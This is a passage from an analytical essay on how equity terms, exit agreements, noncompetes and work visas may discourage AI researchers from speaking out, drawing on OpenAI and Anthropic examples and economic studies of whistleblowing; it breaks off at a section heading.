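Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts also put departing employees' vested equity at risk. Many employees held profit participation units, which are claims on the company's profits, instead of ordinary shares. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed this equity, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so employees who noticed the clause when they joined had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

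The exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the first of two Vox articles by Kelsey Piper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Because of the secrecy term, people who had signed could not warn colleagues about the agreement, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice.

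Contract law normally requires each side to give something, called consideration, in exchange for the other's promise. In exchange for departing employees' silence, OpenAI let them keep equity they had already earned. Companies more often offer severance pay, which an employee can refuse without losing anything she already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

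OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60 days for a release. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and the other asked for two. Company representatives pushed back and warned the second that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reports that most people gave in, though some, including Daniel Kokotajlo, refused.

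One person who refused to sign and hired a lawyer then received different papers. These no longer threatened to cancel his units, but they made him ineligible for future tender offers and any other sale OpenAI arranged unless he signed. This was almost as serious as cancellation because he could hardly sell his equity any other way.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

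Four days later, Piper published a second article with documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents in April 2023, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature shows he approved the documents, but executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so it doesn't prove he knew about this one. Kwon's position is more awkward because the condition was a central term of the letter he signed.

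Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI cancelled vested units, so Altman's claim that it never did so may well be true. But that is a poor measure of how much harm the clause did, because people who gave in to the threat never tested whether OpenAI would carry it out.

OpenAI then withdrew the terms. It promised not to cancel vested equity whether or not people had signed, removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and wrote to former staff to release them from those clauses. The release did not cover people with mutual terms, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It also left ordinary confidentiality duties in place, so a released researcher could call the company reckless but could still breach her contract by publishing the test results that had led her to think so.

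### What the withdrawal left in place

OpenAI kept control over tender offers for about a month after the non-disparagement terms ended. In June 2024 a spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. The main worry, though, was that the company also decided who was eligible, when they could sell and how much. A separate clause let it buy out a former employee's interest at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This alarmed former staff because, each time they received units, they had filed a tax form giving the fair market value as $0. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

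Later that month the company gave up most of these powers. It set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people working for competitors take part in sales, and said it would not enforce the forced buyout clause, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current employees kept priority when more equity was offered than buyers would take. The new policy also left open whether former staff could join donation rounds, in which employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

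Later sales seem to have followed the new policy. Fortune (2024) reported looser rules for former employees in that year's SoftBank tender offer, at $210 a share. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. But a former employee with unsold equity still depends on the company to arrange the next sale. Although OpenAI no longer threatens to exclude critics, some may still keep quiet in case it excludes them.

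In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that other terms in OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to federal whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before passing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. If the allegations are accurate, these terms were more worrying than the ban on criticism, because they could have stopped employees from reporting privately to a regulator.

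In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said that the company was removing them from its standard agreements, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. These clauses came with severance pay and didn't threaten vested stock, so refusing them cost much less than refusing OpenAI's terms.

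### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing gave staff a public market for their vested stock, so they no longer needed the company to arrange a buyer. It also met the listing condition on their RSUs.

Staff still can't sell all their shares at once. Under the lock-up, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results early next year. IBTimes UK reports that these terms also cover eligible former employees. Resigning therefore doesn't automatically give a researcher lower priority than current staff when selling shares, as it once did at OpenAI.

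Further share releases run through 2027. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest covers up to 3 billion shares across all types of holder and comes after the first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. It will therefore happen by mid-May. The seven founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year.

After the first two selling opportunities, most Anthropic employees will have to sell through a preset trading plan. They must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies usually reserve this requirement for senior executives. It lets managers share sensitive information with staff at less risk of insider trading. It also prevents a researcher who plans to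 disclose something damaging from quickly selling her shares first, so she has to risk a fall in their price or delay speaking for months.

The listing also gave employees who pledge shares to charity a vote on certain special matters. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's board. These votes give some staff a formal say in running the company, but a vote on special matters won't help an employee who objects to a particular model release.

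OpenAI's employees still have no public market for their shares. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Altman told staff to expect one "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He reportedly refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion, which pushed the likely date into 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready to list that year. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) warns employees that a lock-up could then delay sales further. Upsetting the company may be especially costly for some of them in the months before a listing.

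### Whether large holdings tie people or free them

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic has 40,000 unvested RSUs. The table shows their value at the April tender price, at the November offer price and at a price 45% above the offer, roughly the share price in early December. The third column assumes that speaking out adds a 30% chance of dismissal, as in the earlier example. The last column shows the value of the next quarterly vesting instalment, assuming twelve equal ones.

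| Share price | Value of 40,000 unvested shares | Expected loss from speaking out | Next quarterly instalment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $25.91 (April tender) | $1.0 million | $311,000 | $86,000 |
| $83 (November offer) | $3.3 million | $996,000 | $277,000 |
| $120.35 (45% above the offer) | $4.8 million | $1,444,000 | $401,000 |

If speaking out is worth $500,000 to her, she would have spoken in April but would stay silent in November, even though her evidence and contract are the same. She also gains more by waiting for the next vesting date, because that instalment is worth $277,000 at the offer price, up from $86,000 in April.

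Suppose a colleague has the same 40,000 unvested shares and another 40,000 that have vested. He could sell 4,000 on the first day and 14,000 after the annual results. If the price stayed at $83, he would have about $1.5 million before tax. If dismissed, he would lose as much unvested stock as she would, but he could more easily afford it. He could pay a lawyer, spend a year without work or take a job at a university. The simple decision rule doesn't account for this because it treats a lost dollar as equally painful to everyone.

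The same stock programme can keep one researcher from speaking out and leave another free to do so, depending mainly on how much stock each has vested and sold. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff have joined since then. On a four-year schedule like Rao's, these newer employees would have vested less than half of their first grant when the company listed. By contrast, the options early employees held at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and many of those employees could probably retire.

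The gap between two outside estimates also suggests that many of Anthropic's new millionaires would lose much of their fortune by leaving now. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees have stakes worth more than $1 million, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. The research firm Sacra counts only vested equity and estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million before tax. Both estimates come from models that use different methods and valuations, and neither firm has seen individual holdings.

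Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, thinks fear of missing out on further gains helped keep staff turnover low at Anthropic. The low exit rates described earlier fit his explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people stayed because they believed in the company. The April tender offer gives some support to this second explanation. Employees who could have sold vested shares chose to keep them, which suggests that many were optimistic about Anthropic and not just waiting for a chance to get out.

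Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, according to an Axios report relayed by Free Press Journal. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Candidates who want the job have a reason to say they would accept this, and even those who mean it may change their minds after the stock has risen for several years.

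## Noncompetes, notice periods and work visas

Of two researchers with the same stock grant, one may find it much harder to leave because of where they work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where noncompetes are void, so a researcher there can quit and join a rival immediately. Google DeepMind has its main office in London, and an English court may enforce a noncompete that keeps a researcher from joining a rival for months. But most American work visas depend on an employer, so a foreign researcher who moves from London to San Francisco to escape a noncompete may need the new employer to keep their permission to work.

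### Leaving DeepMind in Britain

A researcher who resigns in Britain may have to wait out a notice period and then a noncompete. During the notice period she is still an employee and may be on garden leave. The noncompete starts when her employment ends and is usually unpaid. The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) describes a London trader, Damien Couture, who served twelve months' notice and then faced a noncompete of up to another year.

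Fortune (2025) reported that some DeepMind researchers wait six to twelve months, but the wait can be shorter. Edward Hughes, who left DeepMind to co-found the London AI company Inherent, had three months of garden leave, according to The Irish Times.

English courts won't enforce a noncompete that goes further than reasonably necessary to protect an employer's legitimate interests, such as its confidential information. The law sets no maximum length, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026), but the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) says courts are likely to accept more than twelve months only in exceptional cases. Goodwin Procter adds that a time-limited noncompete may be justified when sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from a person's experience. DeepMind could probably defend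 some of its clauses on this ground, since researchers who change jobs can't forget which training methods fail.

A noncompete doesn't stop a researcher from joining a university or a government institute, and it doesn't forbid criticism. It may not affect her at all if she wants to leave the industry. But if she wants to do safety work at another frontier developer, she could spend up to a year without access to any company's newest models.

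Garden leave pays researchers while they wait to start a new job, but it can also delay a warning. A researcher on garden leave still owes her employer confidentiality, and the company can dismiss her and stop her pay if she breaches it. If she waits until the leave ends to speak out, her information may be a year old.

Employers can also shorten these periods, which gives people a reason to leave on good terms. Greg Wilk, now chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, originally had an eighteen-month noncompete. His old employer reduced it to six months of garden leave because he was changing industry. Nothing suggests that Wilk had to keep quiet in return, but a researcher hoping for similar treatment would be unwise to criticise her employer publicly while negotiating.

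Restrictions like these haven't kept DeepMind's researchers from joining rivals. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel all worked in London before leaving for Anthropic in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Most of the recent DeepMind leavers in Zeki's data also went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, but many may have worked in California, so this is weak evidence about British contracts. A noncompete that delayed a move by several months would also have little effect on a count of moves over several years.

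### How much noncompetes reduce job changes

The closest natural experiment is Hawaii's July 2015 ban on noncompetes, which covered only technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with people in other industries in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states, using quarterly employment records from 2013 to early 2017. The ban raised mobility by 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. Average pay for all Hawaii's technology workers rose by only 0.7%, probably because the ban applied only to new contracts and employers rarely renegotiate pay mid-year.

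The 11% increase is proportional, so if 20 of every 100 employees would normally leave in a year, about 22 would leave after a ban. The measure counts all departures, including layoffs, so it doesn't show how many more people went to a competitor.

The effects of noncompetes may build up over a career. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used records from 30 American states from 1991 to 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce noncompetes. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less convincing than the Hawaiian one. People who started in stricter states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry, possibly to get around a noncompete.

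A field experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the noncompete itself. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) worked with two finance firms to randomly vary about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The offers differed in pay, whether they included a noncompete, how long it lasted and how prominently it appeared. Removing the noncompete raised movement between competing employers by 30% to 57% and workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12% to 16%.

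These effects are much larger than Hawaii's, partly because they cover only moves between competitors. If 30% of the people who leave a company go to competitors, and removing noncompetes raises those moves by 40%, total departures rise by 12%. Hawaii's figures also included people who had never signed a noncompete or had signed one before the ban.

DeepMind's researchers differ from both groups. A freelance recruiter on a short contract has little else to lose by switching, so a noncompete may be the main obstacle. A DeepMind researcher also has unvested Google stock to lose, and a rival that badly wants her may be willing to wait a year for her noncompete to end. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that removing noncompetes led to leaks of information, and their data ruled out even small effects. That is less reassuring about DeepMind's researchers than about recruiters, because someone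 who has helped to train Gemini knows much more that a competitor would want.

### Why a void clause can still deter

Some Californian employers still put noncompetes in their contracts, although courts there can't uphold them. The clauses could still benefit an employer if staff believe they are enforceable. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, J. J. Prescott and Evan Starr surveyed American workers and found that people tend to think their noncompetes are enforceable even where the law makes them void. Telling workers that their noncompetes were unenforceable changed their beliefs and plans, but the clauses still had some influence on their decisions about new jobs.

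A person who knows her rights may still want to avoid a lawsuit. Couture's former employer, Jump Trading, sued him for joining a rival. He settled and kept his new job, but only after spending almost £1 million on lawyers. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of a similar lawsuit would face an expected cost of about £100,000, even if she were certain to keep the job. The losing side in an English court also generally pays the winner's costs. In a British survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, around half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete.

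However, noncompetes can't deter people who don't know about them. Many of the recruiters Cowgill and colleagues studied seemed unaware of theirs until the firm contacted them after the job ended. A reminder in an exit letter may therefore have more effect than the original contract. AI researchers are probably better informed than most workers, since they can afford lawyers and have many friends who have changed companies. But people in well-paid jobs also worry about void terms. A DeepMind employee who doubted that Google could enforce a lifetime ban on criticism thought its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

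### British reform

British governments have been considering limits on noncompetes since 2020. In May 2023 the Conservative government announced a three-month cap, but it had not made the cap law by the 2024 election (Mondaq, *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*). In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, many from AI companies, asked ministers to restrict noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. They warned that restricting only noncompetes could lead companies to hold on to staff in other ways (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). The signatories want to hire staff bound by these terms, so they have an interest in the outcome.

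The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on 9 October, and the government confirmed in the autumn Budget that the law would cover the whole economy. It plans to consult again and set out its detailed position in early 2027. Until Parliament passes a law, the existing rules still apply to DeepMind's British contracts.

A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet chosen between a ban, a cap and a salary threshold, or said whether the law will cover existing contracts. If it covers only new contracts, as Hawaii's did, DeepMind's current researchers could still be bound by the noncompetes they have already signed. A study could then compare staff hired just before the change with staff hired just after it, to see whether those without noncompetes raise more concerns. This would test whether noncompetes keep people quiet much better than the studies of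 job changes do.

Employers might replace noncompetes with longer notice periods. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests the government could cap notice periods to prevent this. The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would take deferred pay away from people who join a competitor. For a researcher with a large stock grant, losing it could be worse than a year of paid leave.

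### How American work visas tie people to employers

The H-1B is the main American visa that employers use to sponsor skilled workers. The annual cap is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. The visa lasts up to three years, and the holder can normally renew it once. It covers work for a particular employer, so a new employer must file its own petition before the worker can switch.

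Leading researchers may instead qualify for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. It has no annual cap, but an employer or agent must still file the petition, and changing employers requires a new petition.

Under a 2017 federal rule, people on either visa who lose their jobs generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. They have less time if their authorised stay ends sooner. A researcher laid off in a reorganisation could probably find a job at another AI company in that time, but one dismissed for leaking might not.

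A green card gives permanent residence and ends this dependence, but applying for one through an employer initially strengthens the tie. *The Missing Margin* (Wright, 2026) describes the process. The employer files a labour certification, known as PERM, to establish that no qualified American worker is available for the job, and then an immigrant petition, the I-140. The PERM filing date sets the worker's place in the queue. When she reaches the front, she can file the I-485, the final application for permanent residence.

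| Stage | What she loses by changing employer |
|---|---|
| H-1B, before any green card application | Little, if the new employer's petition succeeds |
| From PERM filing to I-140 approval | The whole application, which she must restart |
| I-140 approved, waiting in the queue | Not her place, but the new employer must repeat the PERM and I-140 steps, which takes one to two years |
| I-140 approved and I-485 pending for at least 180 days | Little, if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation |
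| Green card received | Nothing |

Green card applicants are most closely tied to their employer between PERM filing and I-140 approval. The later wait in the queue ties them less but can last much longer, depending on where they were born. Applicants born in most countries reach the front of the queue 18 to 24 months after PERM filing, while those born in China wait three to five years and those born in India wait seven to ten years or more.

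Employers can also punish an employee without dismissing her or cutting her pay. Sponsorship is voluntary, so a manager can delay her PERM filing or stop supporting her application. She would find it hard to prove retaliation, since companies also delay applications for ordinary reasons such as budgets and layoffs.

Some well-known researchers can avoid much of this. American law lets people of extraordinary ability petition for a green card without an employer's sponsorship or a labour certification, although applicants from countries with long queues may still have to wait. Publications, citations and prizes help prove such ability. Safety researchers who spend their time on confidential tests may have fewer of these, even if they are just as skilled and know more about the dangers of an unreleased model.

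Recent H-1B fees mostly affect people who are new to the system. In September 2026, President Trump extended until September 2027 a $100,000 payment for certain workers coming from abroad (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*). In June, a federal judge had struck down the government's guidance for applying it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, the government could not collect the money during its appeal, though immigration lawyers expected the government to argue that the new proclamation got around the ruling.

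The payment doesn't apply to people already in the United States who are extending their stay or changing status, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*, so it adds little to the cost of moving from one American AI company to another. It could matter to a researcher who had to leave the country after a dismissal and needed a new sponsor to bring her back. A small non-profit might not be able to afford $100,000, though a frontier developer easily could. In August 2026 the government also proposed a fee of about $103,000 on all petitions under the annual cap, which would include those for first-time applicants already in the country, such as graduating students.

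### Whether visa holders change jobs less

Two studies of visa holders seem to disagree. *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt, 2017) used a national survey of American college graduates and found that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. Wright matched LinkedIn career histories to H-1B records and compared the same workers before and after their employers filed for PERM labor certification. After filing, moves to other employers fell by about 27%, and internal moves such as promotions fell by 58% to 65%.

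But the studies agree about the green card process. Hunt found that voluntary moves jumped when visa holders received permanent residence, which only a minority did. The jump suggested that applying had reduced their mobility by about 20%. Her overall comparison of visa holders with natives can hide this effect because it includes people who hadn't applied. Suppose that 10% of natives change jobs each year, and that 10.5% of visa holders do so before applying for a green card, perhaps because people who will move countries for work are readier to change jobs. If applying lowers that rate by a fifth, it falls to 8.4%. If three in ten visa holders are in the middle of an application, the average for all visa holders is 9.9%, almost the same as for natives.

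Canadian evidence is similar. Wright cites a study by Kroft and colleagues in which gaining permanent residence raised job switching by 21.7 percentage points and earnings by 5.7%. The increase in switching suggests that some people had put off a move they already wanted to make. People might also put off speaking out until they have a green card, but none of these studies measured that.

The fall in promotions is harder to interpret. Wright argues that companies promote people partly to stop them from leaving, so they promote less when an employee can't credibly threaten to leave. But a labour certification covers a particular job, and a large change in duties can force the employer to start again, so some companies may hold back promotions to protect an employee's application. The before-and-after comparison also covers only 8% to 9% of the H-1B workers Wright identified, because the rest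 don't appear in both periods.

Both studies cover skilled workers in general, few of whom have several frontier developers competing to hire them. A company that will pay millions for a researcher will also file her petition and restart her green card application, so the 20% and 27% figures probably overstate how much a visa keeps her from joining a rival. Strong competition should also force employers to pay people close to what their work is worth, and Wright's theory predicts that employers who do so will neglect promotions less. But in the data, promotions fell even among the best-paid third of H-1B workers.

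Having many job offers protects a visa holder less when she wants to speak out than when she only wants to change jobs. A researcher who plans a quiet move can have her new employer file its petition before she resigns. If her company dismisses her for going to a regulator, she has 60 days to find a sponsor, and rivals may withdraw their offers once they learn why she lost her job. A visa could therefore have little effect on how often AI researchers change companies but still make them less willing to report a danger. Hunt and Wright studied only job moves, though a study discussed in the next section links H-1B workers to corporate misreporting. A visa holder with something to report may be safest waiting for her green card, which could take ten years if she was born in India.

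## Field studies of whistleblowing in other industries

Studies of noncompetes and visas count job moves, so they can't show whether people with less to lose also speak out more. Economists and accounting researchers have tested this in other industries, usually by finding an event that changed how much losing a job would hurt workers, then looking at what those workers reported. No one can count the complaints people decided not to make, so how far to trust each study depends largely on how the researchers got around this problem.

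### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

American states set their own unemployment benefits. When a state raises them, being fired costs a worker less, but workplaces don't become more dangerous and complaining doesn't become easier. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether workers sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety after large increases in these benefits.

Complaints did rise, and so did violations and penalties. If workers with less to lose had merely filed more petty or spiteful complaints, the regulator would have had little reason to impose more penalties. The effects were concentrated at companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. A general change in a state's economy would not obviously affect those companies most.

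An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is a projection, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a lost wage. As an invented example, if an increase in benefits covered a twentieth of the cost of losing a job and raised complaints by about 1.8%, extending that effect in a straight line to the whole cost would give roughly 37%. Any such projection has to assume how people would respond to far more protection than anyone in the data received.

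Even at face value, the estimate implies 137 complaints for every 100 today, so other causes may also keep employees silent. More generous benefits would not help employees who don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or who doubt that a regulator will investigate, and *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that both problems are common.

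Unemployment benefits also affect hiring and pay, which could distort the result. *Unemployment Insurance, Starting Salaries, and Jobs* (Dahl and Knepper, 2026) studied seven states that permanently cut benefits by 30% to 64%. Employment grew 0.8% to 1.3% more at workplaces in those states than at the same companies' workplaces elsewhere, and starting salaries were 1.2% to 5.5% lower. If increases in benefits have the opposite effects, they leave companies with slightly fewer employees, who would presumably file slightly fewer complaints. Higher starting pay would also give new employees more to lose. Both effects would make the increase in complaints look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain it.

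Research on laws against retaliatory firing provides some further support. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted a rule against firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Because the rule protected both groups, we can't tell how much whistleblowing contributed to the fall.

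### Outside options and sexual harassment

About 1 in 28 American workers say in anonymous surveys that they were sexually harassed at work in the past year. Only about 1 in 11,000 file a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) tested whether fear of dismissal explains part of the gap. Workers have reason to be afraid, because the agency tells the employer about a charge within ten days, and about 64% of harassment charges include an allegation of retaliation.

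In their model, a worker compares what she could gain by filing with what she would lose if her employer fired her. Leaving out the harassment itself, the loss is

*L* = *w* − [*q* × *w′* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

where *w* is her present wage, *q* is her chance of finding another job, *w′* is the wage it would pay and *b* is the unemployment benefit she would receive if she didn't find one. The loss grows when jobs become scarce or benefits fall, and she then puts up with more before she files. The charges that still reach the EEOC should therefore be more serious on average, and the agency should find merit in a larger share of them. Dahl and Knepper treat a rise in that share as a sign that more people are keeping quiet.

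Dahl and Knepper used a cut to North Carolina's unemployment benefits as a natural experiment. In July 2013 the state, whose unemployment fund was close to insolvency, cut the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, which halved the most a worker could receive, from about $14,000 to $7,000. In the version of the study published in 2026, they report that the share of harassment charges with merit then rose by 6.7 percentage points, from 21.1%, relative to other Southern states that hadn't changed their benefits.

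The weak point is the inference from the share of charges with merit to the amount of underreporting. In the 2022 version, Dahl and Knepper estimated that the cut had increased underreporting by about 28%. Workers had filed 778 charges since the cut, and Dahl and Knepper calculated that another 307 charges without merit would return the share with merit to its old level. Those 307 would make up 28% of the resulting total of 1,085. But if workers had simply not filed those 307 charges, the number of charges should have fallen by 28%. It fell by about 2%, and the margin of error rules out a fall much larger than 16%.

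Dahl and Knepper suggest that employers allowed more harassment once workers became less willing to report it, and that new charges replaced the ones workers no longer filed. This is plausible, but they couldn't observe it directly. Another possibility is that workers short of money settled more readily, and the EEOC counts a settled charge as having merit. To check this, they looked at settlements and the agency's own findings separately, and found similar results.

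Their estimate that underreporting rose by about 4% for every $1,000 of lost benefits is also probably too high, because it includes only the $7,000 lost in state benefits. The cut also disqualified North Carolina's workers from up to 47 weeks of federal benefits, until that programme ended in December 2013.

Recessions had a much smaller effect. In the published version, a one-point rise in a county's unemployment rate increased the share of charges with merit by only 0.07 points, from 25.5%. At that rate, the 5.5-point rise in unemployment during the Great Recession would have added about 0.4 points, a sixteenth of the effect in North Carolina. A different measure of unemployment gives about 2.2 points. Dahl and Knepper suggest that workers value benefits more when jobs are scarce, as they still were in North Carolina in 2013. But it would be odd for a cut in benefits to frighten people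 so much more than a severe recession, so the North Carolina estimate may be too large.

Other results make a coincidence less likely. Unemployment had no clear effect on the merit of discrimination charges that didn't involve harassment. Its effect on the merit of sexual harassment charges was stronger at workplaces where men held more of the management jobs. Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" also rose to two and a half times their 2004 level when national unemployment peaked, while formal charges changed little. Searches are a loose measure, because people also look up the phrase for training courses or after reading the news, but there is no obvious reason why either would follow the unemployment rate.

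### Stock options and financial misreporting

Companies usually misreport their finances to make their results look better and keep the share price up, so misreporting is a good test of whether staff keep quiet to protect the value of their stock. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting than in other years, and more than comparison companies did.

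Call and colleagues studied 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. According to CFO magazine, the misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at comparison companies. Misreporting companies that faced no whistleblowing allegation from an employee had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those that did. They concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

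The accounting scholar Richard Sloan disputed this conclusion in the same issue of the journal. His *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for further research to rule out other explanations. The conclusion combines two claims, that managers grant options to buy silence and that the options work. It helps to test them separately.

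Managers have another reason to grant options while they are misreporting. If they know the share price is too high, paying staff in stock is cheaper than it looks, whether or not they fear whistleblowers. This would explain why a company grants more options in the years when it misreports, and comparing those years with its honest ones couldn't rule this explanation out. The timing of the grants is therefore weak evidence of what managers intended.

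The gap between 2.44% and 1.37% could partly reflect company size. A company with 50,000 employees has many more potential whistleblowers than one with 500, and large, established companies may grant a smaller fraction of their shares. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but staff optimism, the selection problem described earlier, is harder to adjust for.

The sums also look small. Suppose a misreporting company is worth $1 billion and has 2,000 ordinary employees. Options on 2.44% of its shares would cover about $12,200 of stock per employee, and options on 1.37% would cover about $6,850. An option is worth less than the share it covers, so the difference would be worth less than $5,350 per person, and few people would conceal a fraud for that amount. The accountants who knew about the fraud may have received much more, but we can't tell from a company-wide percentage.

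The comparison might instead understate how much the options discouraged whistleblowing. Managers who wanted to buy silence would probably grant the most options where they thought someone was likely to talk, so the companies with the largest grants would have started with the highest risk of exposure. The study also covers only misreporting that led to legal action, so it may miss companies where options kept everyone quiet.

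Sloan's objection to the causal claim is therefore sound, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. A study that followed the same employees as their options vested would be more convincing, and laboratory experiments can assign stock pay at random.

### Visas, immigration enforcement and secrecy agreements

A study by Nemit Shroff and co-authors links companies' employment of H-1B workers to financial misreporting. One possible reason is that people whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer are less willing to challenge its accounts. Ron Hira, a political scientist who studies the H-1B programme, has criticised the study's data.

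Research on the programme often suffers from poor data. One widely used public source is the labour condition application, which an employer files before petitioning for a worker. The employer may never fill the job it describes, so these applications can overstate how many visa holders a company has. Even an accurate headcount wouldn't settle the question, because fast-growing companies may both hire more foreign staff and have weaker financial controls. A link across companies also doesn't show that any visa holder noticed a false figure and kept quiet about it. Comparing the same employees before and after they received green cards would provide much stronger evidence.

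Research on immigration enforcement examines the decision to complain more directly. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied Secure Communities, a federal programme that used local arrests to identify people for deportation. By Dahl and Knepper's summary, the programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and injury rates then rose. If complaints had fallen because workplaces had become safer, injuries should have fallen too.

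Deportation is a more serious threat than anything most AI researchers on work visas face. They have legal status, can usually afford lawyers and would have some time to find a new sponsor if dismissed. The study is still good evidence that fear about immigration status can keep people from reporting dangers they face themselves, but it is less clear how that fear affects people reporting dangers that others face.

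Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied changes in state laws on secrecy agreements in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). According to Dahl and Knepper, where the law became less restrictive, employees rated their companies lower in reviews, and a larger share of reviews used words related to bullying or harassment. Companies had no obvious reason to treat staff worse after the law changed, so employees probably became more willing to describe what was already happening. But posting a critical review is much less risky than reporting to a regulator, and neither the ratings nor the wording shows whether anyone disclosed a serious danger.

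### What happened to people who reported fraud

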